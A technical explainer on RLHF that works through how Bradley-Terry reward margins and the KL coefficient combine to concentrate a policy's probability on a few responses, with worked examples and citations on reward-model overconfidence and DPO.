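# Overconfident Bradley-Terry reward margins and the sharpening of KL-regularized policies

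## Preference comparisons, reward scores and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it answers by sampling one according to those probabilities. RLHF makes the responses people prefer more probable. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses. They fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices, so that it can score any response with a single number. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging from the model they started with.

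In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which in RLHF is the language model being trained. The reference policy is the same model before reinforcement learning began. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reference policy usually behaves acceptably in some respects already. Straying from it therefore risks losing that behavior.

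Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were early to apply this recipe to large pretrained models, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They chose comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, and because comparisons were almost as useful as such scores in tests on synthetic tasks.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Suppose the reference policy writes two stories for this prompt, a gentle one (A) and a comic one (B). An annotator reads both and picks A. The dataset entry then consists of the prompt, the winner (A) and the loser (B).

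A binary label may leave out how strongly the annotator preferred one response. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used an interface at Anthropic that let annotators mark the strength of their preference. They dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally, with no ties, so the remaining mild preferences counted as much as emphatic ones in training. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons from each reading by having annotators rank four to nine responses at once, with 36 pairs in a ranking of nine.

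The reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns a numerical score. Once it is fitted, developers need no more human labels for the rest of the run. The policy writes a story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more probable. People's feelings about bears and seals now affect the policy only through the scores, so the size of the gap between two scores matters a good deal.

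### From preference rates to reward margins

The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment in 1952; sports analysts and psychologists used it long before anyone trained a chatbot with it. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 becomes

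P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r₁ − r₂ is the reward margin, and it equals log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference. If six people in ten prefer story A, the odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5, so the margin is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

| Preference rate | Reward margin | Elo points |
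|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 73 to 27 | 1.0 | 174 |
| 90 to 10 | 2.2 | 382 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 800 |

The last column converts reward margins to Elo, the chess rating system, using the conversion given by Bai and colleagues, in which one unit of margin is worth about 174 points. The same change in preference probability requires a larger change in margin near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 units, while going from 90% to 99% takes 2.4, and no finite margin corresponds to a 100 to 0 split.

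*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. Under this definition, a 60 to 40 split describes a population, and the four people in ten who chose the comic story did so because their taste differs, not by mistake.

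Typical margins between model responses are probably not large. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16, a margin of about 1.6. In practice the split varies, with some pairs nearly unanimous and others close to evenly split.

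Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the logistic loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over all comparisons, where r_w is the winner's score and r_l is the loser's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.11 when the winner's score is 2.2 higher and rises to 2.3 when the loser's score is 2.2 higher.

This asymmetry is what pulls the margin towards the true preference rate. Take ten labels on the two stories, six for A and four for B. A margin of zero gives an average loss of 0.693. A margin of 2.2 in A's favour does well on six labels and badly on four, for an average of 0.98. The lowest point, 0.673, lies at a margin of 0.41. In general, if a share p of the labels favours A, the slope of the average loss at margin m is σ(m) − p, which is zero exactly where the implied preference rate equals the observed one. (Where all the labels agree there is no such point, and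 the loss goes on falling as the margin grows.)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) explicitly trains its reward model to predict log-odds. Preference datasets usually have only a few labels per pair, so the network has to estimate the preference rate for one pair from its fit to many similar pairs.

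### The zero is arbitrary and the unit is not

The formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons do not determine the scores' overall level. Adding 5 to the score of every bear story changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Developers can therefore choose where to put zero. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A raw score of 3 is not high or low in itself, and comparing the scores of a bear story and a list of career ideas does not show which is the better answer to its own prompt.

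Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the predicted preferences. Doubling every score, for example, raises a margin of 0.41 to 0.81 and changes a predicted split of 60 to 40 into 69 to 31. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model of uncertain quality, in which the noise in a comparison follows a logistic distribution with scale parameter s. The preference probability is then σ((r₁ − r₂)/s). Bradley-Terry is the case s = 1, so one unit of reward equals one unit of the noise scale. Ziegler and colleagues changed this unit when they rescaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1. After such rescaling, a margin of 0.41 no longer corresponds to a 60 to 40 split, except by coincidence.

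The model also assumes that a single score can represent each response. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own preference rate, and Bradley-Terry has to reproduce all 45 rates from ten scores. Only nine of those scores are free, because adding the same constant to all ten changes nothing. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard example of where this fails, since no set of scores can place rock above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock. When human preferences are cyclic, or merely fit the formula badly, the fitted margins are a compromise among pairs.

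### The penalty for drift

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For each response y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over responses drawn from the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. If the reference policy writes only stories A and B, each with probability one half, then a policy identical to it has a KL divergence of 0, a policy that writes A 80% of the time and B 20% has a divergence of 0.19, and a policy that always writes A has a divergence of 0.69.

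Policy training then maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward under the policy minus the divergence multiplied by β, the KL coefficient. (Azar and colleagues write τ for the same quantity.) Suppose A's score is 0.41 above B's. Moving from 50% to 80% for A raises the expected reward by 0.12. With β at 1 the move costs 0.19 and is not worth making; with β at 0.1 it costs 0.02 and is. The policy that strikes the best balance, the optimal policy, has an exact formula, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

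Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate, and it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. Rafailov and colleagues also credit it with preserving variety.

How much protection the KL penalty gives depends on its coefficient β, which Bai and colleagues set to only 0.001. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1, less than the reward margin for a 53-to-47 preference. They suspected that the penalty had little effect for most of training and might be unnecessary.

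Another oddity is that the reward model's unit comes from predicting choices between two responses, but the objective weighs the score against a divergence between distributions over all responses. Nothing in the Bradley-Terry model requires this. Bai and colleagues remark that there is "no good reason" to use the preference score directly as the reward, and that they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had.

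### Fitting the policy directly

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same target without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. They rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], where the ratio is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the response's probability. DPO puts this implicit reward into the ordinary logistic loss and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons.

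With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled story A's probability and halved story B's has an implicit margin of 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a preference of about 53 to 47. If the annotators split 60 to 40, the loss pushes the two probabilities further apart. Azar and colleagues explain that DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches its best fit. In practice neither condition holds exactly, and the two methods can produce different policies.

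### Acceptable responses and the question about them

A concentrated policy suits some prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, where variety has no use. It is less suitable for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data. From here on, a response is called acceptable if reasonable people would be content with it, even if they might prefer another. The gentle story and the comic story are both acceptable, but a story that leaves out the seal is not.

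Such cases are common, and people disagree about them. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real users. For each of 50 prompts, they took ten pairs of responses and asked 25 people to judge each pair. The annotators often disagreed, on some pairs almost evenly, and the average quality ratings of competing answers were often similar. For pairs like these, an accurate reward margin is small.

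A policy that matched people's mild preference for one story over the other would keep writing both. Bai and colleagues observe that language models typically have much narrower output distributions after reinforcement learning. This concentration of probability on fewer responses than the reference policy favoured is called sharpening. It can leave almost all the probability on one acceptable response even when people only mildly prefer it, and there are three views of why. The first is that the reward model's loss encourages ever larger margins on near-unanimous comparisons, including any pair with a single label, so the margins become overconfident, meaning more lopsided than people's actual preferences. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the policy objective, whose optimum at a low β is concentrated even when the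 rewards are accurate. The third view is that the outcome depends on the conditions of training, because real reward models stop short of their best fit and real policies stop short of their optimum.

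## How a reward gap becomes a probability ratio in the optimal policy

The three views differ on what happens in practice, but all are based on the same formula for the optimal policy. The formula holds for any reward function, accurate or not, and applies to each prompt separately.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in full. Writing out the expected reward and the KL penalty turns the objective into a single sum over responses:

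Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves the best policy unchanged:

Σ π(y) [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

The term r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]).

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the weights in square brackets, except that the weights do not sum to one. Call their sum Z, the partition function. Dividing each weight by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

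π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z.

Z depends on the rewards and the reference policy but not on the policy being trained, so training can lower only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The optimal policy is therefore π*.

The two bear stories provide a check. The reference policy writes each half the time, and A's score is 0.41 higher than B's, so we can set B's score to 0 and A's to 0.41. With β at 1, A's weight is 0.5 × exp(0.41) ≈ 0.75 and B's is 0.5. The weights sum to 1.25, so the optimal policy writes A 60% of the time. Its objective is 0.223, compared with 0.203 for the reference policy.

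Any policy's objective value falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the policy's KL divergence from π*. Training therefore means matching a fixed target distribution, π*, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that each gradient step on the objective is also a gradient descent step on that divergence.

### The ratio of two responses

Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real language model. Llama models choose among 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, so there are about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens. Fortunately Z is the same for every response to a prompt, and it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

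π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

The first factor is how much more often the reference policy generates A than B. The second depends only on the reward margin and β. Because the margin is in an exponent, adding the same amount to it always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

If the reward model is accurate, the margin is the log-odds of the human preference, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A. Substituting this removes the exponential:

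π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) prove this version for DPO in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. They point out that the probability ratios between responses determine the whole policy, so the formula needs neither a separate reward model nor Z.

At β = 1, training multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is the square of the preference odds, and at β = 0.1 it is their tenth power. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, includes a related case in which the reward is the log-ratio between a target policy and the reference policy. The optimal policy then reproduces the target at β = 1 and exaggerates the target's differences from the reference at smaller values.

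The exponential depends on the direction of the KL penalty, which usually averages over responses from the new policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also derives the optimum when the penalty averages over responses from the reference policy instead. Each probability is then β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. For the two stories, this gives A about 60% at β = 1 and 89% at β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore still shifts much of the probability to A, but the result is well below the 98% that the usual penalty gives at β = 0.1.

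### Two stories and a 60 to 40 preference

Suppose again that the reference policy generates the two stories equally often, that six in ten people prefer A, and that the reward model has learned this preference rate exactly. The table shows the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty.

| β | Power (1/β) | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
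| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |

The optimal policy matches the split in people's preferences only when β = 1. At β = 0.1, even with no error in the reward model, the comic story appears about once in 59 samples, although four people in ten prefer it.

When the reference probabilities are equal and β = 0.1, even a 55 to 45 preference becomes 88 to 12 in the optimal policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives preferences above 70% as an extreme case in which the same β pushes the policy's preference past 99%. With equal reference probabilities, a preference of just over 61% is enough to pass 99%.

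At β = 0.1, keeping a small probability of B also adds very little to the objective. A policy that always writes A scores 0.336, and the maximum is 0.338. At β = 1, the same policy would score −0.288, far below the reference policy.

Assuming equal reference probabilities is a simplification, and it is unrealistic for two particular texts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* compares pairs of generated responses using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Within a pair, the reference model very often gave one response nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's implied preferences were much more evenly spread. The paper's tentative explanation is length, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks exponentially as the text grows.

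Ten extra tokens, each with probability one half, make a text 1,024 times less likely under the reference policy. If people prefer this longer text by 60 to 40, training at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by 58, and the shorter text is still about 18 times as likely. The odds between two texts under the trained policy therefore match people's preference only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives both texts the same probability.

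The example is more realistic for kinds of story than for individual texts. If all gentle stories share one score and all comic stories share another, the formula also holds for the two groups, with each group's total reference probability in place of a single story's. A reference policy could plausibly produce gentle and comic stories about equally often, even though no two individual stories are equally likely.

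### Five acceptable responses

Suppose the reference policy writes five responses equally often, and their rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the better of two neighbouring responses only 56% of the time, and the best response over the worst 73% of the time. The last column doubles every reward margin.

| Reward | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, margins doubled |
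|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31% | 92% | 99.3% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 24% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 19% | 0.6% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 15% | 0.05% | below 0.001% |
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| Effective number | 5 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 1.04 |

The bottom row gives the effective number of responses, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y). This is the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy. Very rare responses add little to it. At β = 1 the policy is almost as varied as the reference policy, while at β = 0.1 it is only slightly more varied than a policy with a single response.

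The resulting gain in human preference is modest. People would prefer the optimal policy's responses to the reference policy's about 53% of the time at β = 1 and 61% at β = 0.1. Always giving the top response would raise this to 62%.

With more responses, the top one may end up with a much smaller share. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 1,001 stories, and people prefer one of them to each of the others by 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the preferred story becomes 58 times as likely as any other single story, but because there are 1,000 others, its share rises only from 0.1% to 5.5%. A large ratio between two responses therefore doesn't prove that the policy has collapsed onto one of them.

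In a large pool, though, rewards usually vary, and the best responses gain probability relative to all the others combined. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly from millions of responses whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The optimal policy's effective number of responses is smaller than the reference policy's by a factor of exp(s² / 2β²). If s is 0.35, as for the five rewards above, the effective number falls by about 6% at β = 1 and by a factor of roughly 500 at β = 0.1. A pool of five million would still leave about ten thousand responses in effective use, but all from the far upper end of the reward scale.

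### The reference policy as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. They first consider maximizing reward without a penalty, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the rewards capture human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and regard it as a flaw in the objective that better exploration or a better reward model would not fix.

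With the KL penalty, the reference policy acts as a prior, the distribution held before seeing any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. Making this exact requires every reward to be zero or less, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a response is satisfactory. Any set of rewards with a maximum can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting the same constant from every reward does not change the optimal policy.

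For the two stories, A's reward becomes 0 and B's becomes −0.41. At β = 1, story A always passes and story B passes two times in three. If we sample stories from the reference policy and discard those that fail, then of every six samples, on average, three are A and all pass, and three are B and two pass. The remaining stories are 60% A and 40% B.

At β = 0.1, story B passes with probability (2/3)^10, or about one time in 58. This equals its chance of passing the original test ten times in a row, if the results are independent. In this sense, setting β = 0.1 amounts to counting each preference as ten independent ones with the same 60 to 40 odds.

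Practitioners sometimes make a similar adjustment in Bayesian neural networks, sharpening the posterior with a "temperature" T below 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) describes this as "overcounting the data by a factor of 1/T". That procedure also raises the prior to the power 1/T, whereas the RLHF formula repeats only the evidence and includes the reference policy once, whatever the value of β.

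Whether repetition is a mistake depends on what a 60 to 40 split means. If one story were objectively better and each person had a 60% chance of spotting it, ten independent votes for A would be good reason to write A almost always. But when both responses are acceptable, the split is more naturally read as a difference in taste. In that case, asking more people makes the 60% estimate more precise but does not move it towards 98%.

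Korbak and colleagues note that β can be absorbed into the reward, so the optimal policy at any β is a posterior for some choice of evidence. Bayes' rule therefore does not determine β, and β = 1 is special only because Bradley-Terry fixes the unit of reward. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when such an update is literally a posterior within one fixed probabilistic model, and finds that even then the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary.

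Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. The worked examples suggest a limit to this, because a posterior keeps the variety of its prior only while the evidence is weak, and a small β turns even mild preferences into strong evidence. Their framework usefully distinguishes choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach a good one, though the formula describes only the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the formal equivalence probably does not hold when developers limit drift by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty.

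### Scaling the rewards is the same as changing β

The formula contains the reward only in the combination r/β. Multiplying every reward by a constant c therefore has the same effect as dividing β by c:

exp(c r(y) / β) = exp(r(y) / (β/c)).

The last column of the five-response table could also be headed "β = 0.05, original margins". The equivalence holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, because E[c r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) is c times the objective with the original rewards and a KL coefficient of β/c.

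Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, turn this into a way of changing β after training has finished. Given the reference policy and one policy trained at β, the optimal policy for β/λ is proportional to

π_ref(y) × [π*(y) / π_ref(y)]^λ.

For the two stories, the policy trained at β = 1 writes A 60% of the time, and the reference policy writes it 50% of the time. Setting λ to 10 raises the odds ratio, 1.5, to the tenth power, which again gives odds of 58 to 1 for A, without retraining. A real model writes one token at a time, so Liu and colleagues approximate this adjustment by applying the rule to each token's probabilities. They report that the adjusted models behave very similarly to models retrained at the corresponding β. In one example, though, a chat model's answer began to lose coherence at λ = 10.

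DPO has a similar ambiguity. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the coefficient in the DPO loss as the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the noise in annotators' choices. Preference data determine only this ratio. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same loss as a KL coefficient of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2, so trying different values of the DPO coefficient cannot separate the KL coefficient from the noise scale. Kruzhilov also shows that the DPO coefficient changes the size of each training step, so two runs with different coefficients may stop at different distances from their optima.

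The equivalence also shows how β could compensate for an overconfident reward model. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between the stories but the reward model implies 90 to 10, a margin of 2.2 instead of 0.41. At β = 1 the policy writes A 90% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the odds of it writing A are about 3.5 billion to one. Restoring the true split would take a β of about 5.4, the ratio of the two margins. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* similarly suggests that β may help calibrate an imperfect reward model, since r/β can be closer to the true reward than r is.

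A single β can correct every margin only if all of them are inflated by the same factor. Suppose the reward model gives the right margin for a second pair of responses, on which people split 80 to 20. The β of 5.4 that corrects the first pair would flatten the policy's split on the second to 56 to 44. If the reward model inflates some margins more than others, as the first view predicts for near-unanimous comparisons, no single β corrects them all.

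Uniform inflation of the reward margins can't be detected from the policy alone. A policy that writes the gentle story 58 times for every comic one could come from an accurate reward model and a β of 0.1. It could equally come from a β of 1 and a reward model whose margins are ten times too large, so that it implies a 98% preference where people split 60 to 40. Telling the two apart requires the reward model's scores, in their original units, and a count of how many people prefer each response.

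## The view that the reward model's loss inflates the gaps

When every label on a pair favours the same response, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, no matter how many people would choose the other response. On this view, this makes reward margins overconfident, and the policy objective then turns them into a very concentrated policy. If so, the problem would be widespread, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, still describes Bradley-Terry as the standard design for reward models.

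### Why the margin keeps growing

For a single label in favour of story A, the loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is A's margin over B. It falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6 and 0.00005 at 10, but no finite margin brings it to zero. The scores are also unbounded, as in the derivation of the loss in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The slope of the loss is −σ(−Δ), so each step of gradient descent raises the margin by the learning rate times σ(−Δ). The value of σ(−Δ) is one half at a margin of 0 and roughly e^(−Δ) at large margins. The gradients therefore become small once the model is confident (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes them as vanishing), but they shrink too slowly to stop the margin from growing.

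To see how fast the margin grows, suppose that training adjusts this one margin directly, in steps small enough to treat as continuous. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Then

dΔ/dt = σ(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from a margin of 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + t.

When t is large, e^Δ makes up nearly all of the left-hand side, so Δ ≈ log t. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(Δ/β), or about t^(1/β). The margin grows slowly, as log t, but the exponential in the policy formula cancels the logarithm.

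| Training time t | Margin | Implied preference | Loss | Odds of A to B, β = 1 | Odds of A to B, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.50 | 1.6 to 1 | 84 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 8.8 to 1 | 3 billion to 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 96 to 1 | 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 994 to 1 | 9 × 10²⁹ to 1 |

The odds in the table assume equal reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, doubling the training time t eventually multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If people really split 60 to 40, the margin is correct at about t = 0.9, when the loss is still 0.51. Most of the reduction in loss comes later, as the margin moves further from its correct value.

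### Growth across a whole dataset

A reward model usually ends in a linear layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the response's features. The margin for a pair is the same weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. The data are separable if some choice of weights ranks every pair as the annotators did. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so again there is no best fit.

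Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that in this case, if the learning rate is small enough, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are a fixed vector times log t, plus a remainder. The remainder grows far more slowly than log t, if at all. The fixed vector is the shortest one that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. So in the long run, the pairs hardest to separate have margins of about log t, and other pairs have larger ones.

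The direction of the weights therefore settles while their length keeps increasing. Further training then multiplies all the margins by nearly the same factor, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as lowering β. The relative sizes of the margins depend on how the features are arranged and need not match how strongly people prefer one response to another.

Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal this growth. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier with a closely related loss for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the norm of the weights roughly doubled. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the classifier became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

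They recommend using the held-out error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for a classifier if only its answers matter, but it is riskier for a reward model because the policy also depends on the sizes of the margins. A developer who picks the version with the best ranking accuracy could end up with badly inflated margins.

The theorem applies to linear models, but only to special cases of deep networks, such as those where only the last layer is still changing. The optimizer also matters. In one example, Adam, which is widely used to train language models, led to a different direction from plain gradient descent.

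### Unanimous labels without unanimous people

Azar and colleagues consider a pair of responses where everyone prefers A to B. The preference rate p is 1, so Bradley-Terry requires an infinite margin. The optimal policy then never produces B, whatever β is, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair.

If everyone really does prefer A, losing B may not matter much. But Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are only a few labels. If the annotators choose independently, the chance that all n labels favour the majority's choice is p^n:

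| Share of people preferring A | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

If people prefer one response to another 80 to 20, the pair needs 14 labels before the chance that they all agree falls below 5%. With one label, every pair looks unanimous. For the 80 to 20 pair, that label favours the minority's choice one time in five, and the best-fitting margin is then infinite in the wrong direction.

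A dataset with only one label per pair can't show that annotators disagreed about a given pair, even if they split almost evenly, as they did on some pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*.

### One bad label among a thousand good ones

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the damage with a three-armed bandit, a decision problem with three options ("arms"). Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. Under Bradley-Terry, people prefer arm 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2 but only one of arms 1 and 3.

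The thousand labels give a precise estimate of the margin between arms 1 and 2, at 1 give or take about 0.07. The margin between arms 1 and 3 depends entirely on one label. That label favours arm 1 with probability 0.73, in which case the fitted margin has the right sign but grows without limit. The optimal policy then never chooses arm 3, although 27% of people would prefer it to arm 1.

With probability 0.27, the label favours arm 3 and the margin diverges in the wrong direction. The optimal policy then chooses arm 3 every time, at any β, and earns a true reward of 0. A reference policy that chose evenly among the arms would earn one third on average. The other thousand labels can't correct the mistake because none of them involves arm 3.

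Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward model's expected loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily larger than the true model's. In their construction, each comparison has a 1 in n chance of involving arm 3. Exactly one comparison involves arm 3 about 37% of the time, and its label is wrong in 27% of those cases, or about 10% of the time overall.

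The risk rises with the number of rarely compared arms. If the dataset compares arm 1 once with each of ten inferior arms, arm 1 loses at least one comparison 96% of the time. More data would fix the problem if every pair kept its share of the comparisons as the dataset grew, because the fitted rewards would then converge to the true ones. But language models can produce so many responses that most pairs never appear in the data.

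### The same problem in DPO

DPO's implicit margin is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy changes the odds between two responses, relative to the reference policy. Exactly fitting a pair on which all annotators agree would therefore require changing the odds by an infinite factor.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the odds of the winner against the loser grow without bound at every positive β, if no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. Changing β can only affect how quickly the odds grow during training.

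If gradient descent adjusts the log-odds directly, the implicit margin grows as in the earlier calculation, but with β²t in place of t. One factor of β comes from the slope of the loss, and the other from converting log-odds into a margin. At β = 0.1, reaching a given implicit margin therefore takes 100 times as long. But by the time the implicit preference is 90%, the odds have already shifted by a factor of 3.5 billion.

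In a small experiment, Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on three responses, with one label for each pair. The labels formed a consistent ranking, in which the top response beat both others and the middle one beat the last. After 18,000 training steps, the policy always chose the top response, at every β they tried. Such rankings arise easily by chance. If people were indifferent among the three responses, so that each label was a coin toss, six of the eight possible sets of labels would still form a consistent ranking.

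DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero at any β. Azar and colleagues expect this to be much more common in real data, since many responses appear only once or twice. Mislabelled pairs may also have an outsized influence. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that they are likely to produce strong updates, and that DPO gives weak and strong preferences the same weight.

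A DPO policy may rarely produce the preferred response even as the odds of that response over the rejected one grow without limit. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can decrease while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls faster. Fisch and colleagues show that the loss can reach its minimum with almost all the probability on responses that appear nowhere in the dataset. The policy might learn to avoid the comic story and still rarely write the gentle one.

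A separate reward model offers some protection because its scores are finite whenever training stops, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. Azar and colleagues suggest that underfitted reward models may be why standard RLHF is more robust than DPO. Their argument belongs to the view that training conditions matter most.

### Whether shared parameters keep margins finite

The main objection to blaming the loss, and a good one, is that the bandit and the proof about DPO treat each response as unrelated to the others. A neural network scores every response with the same parameters, so a label on one pair affects the margins of similar pairs.

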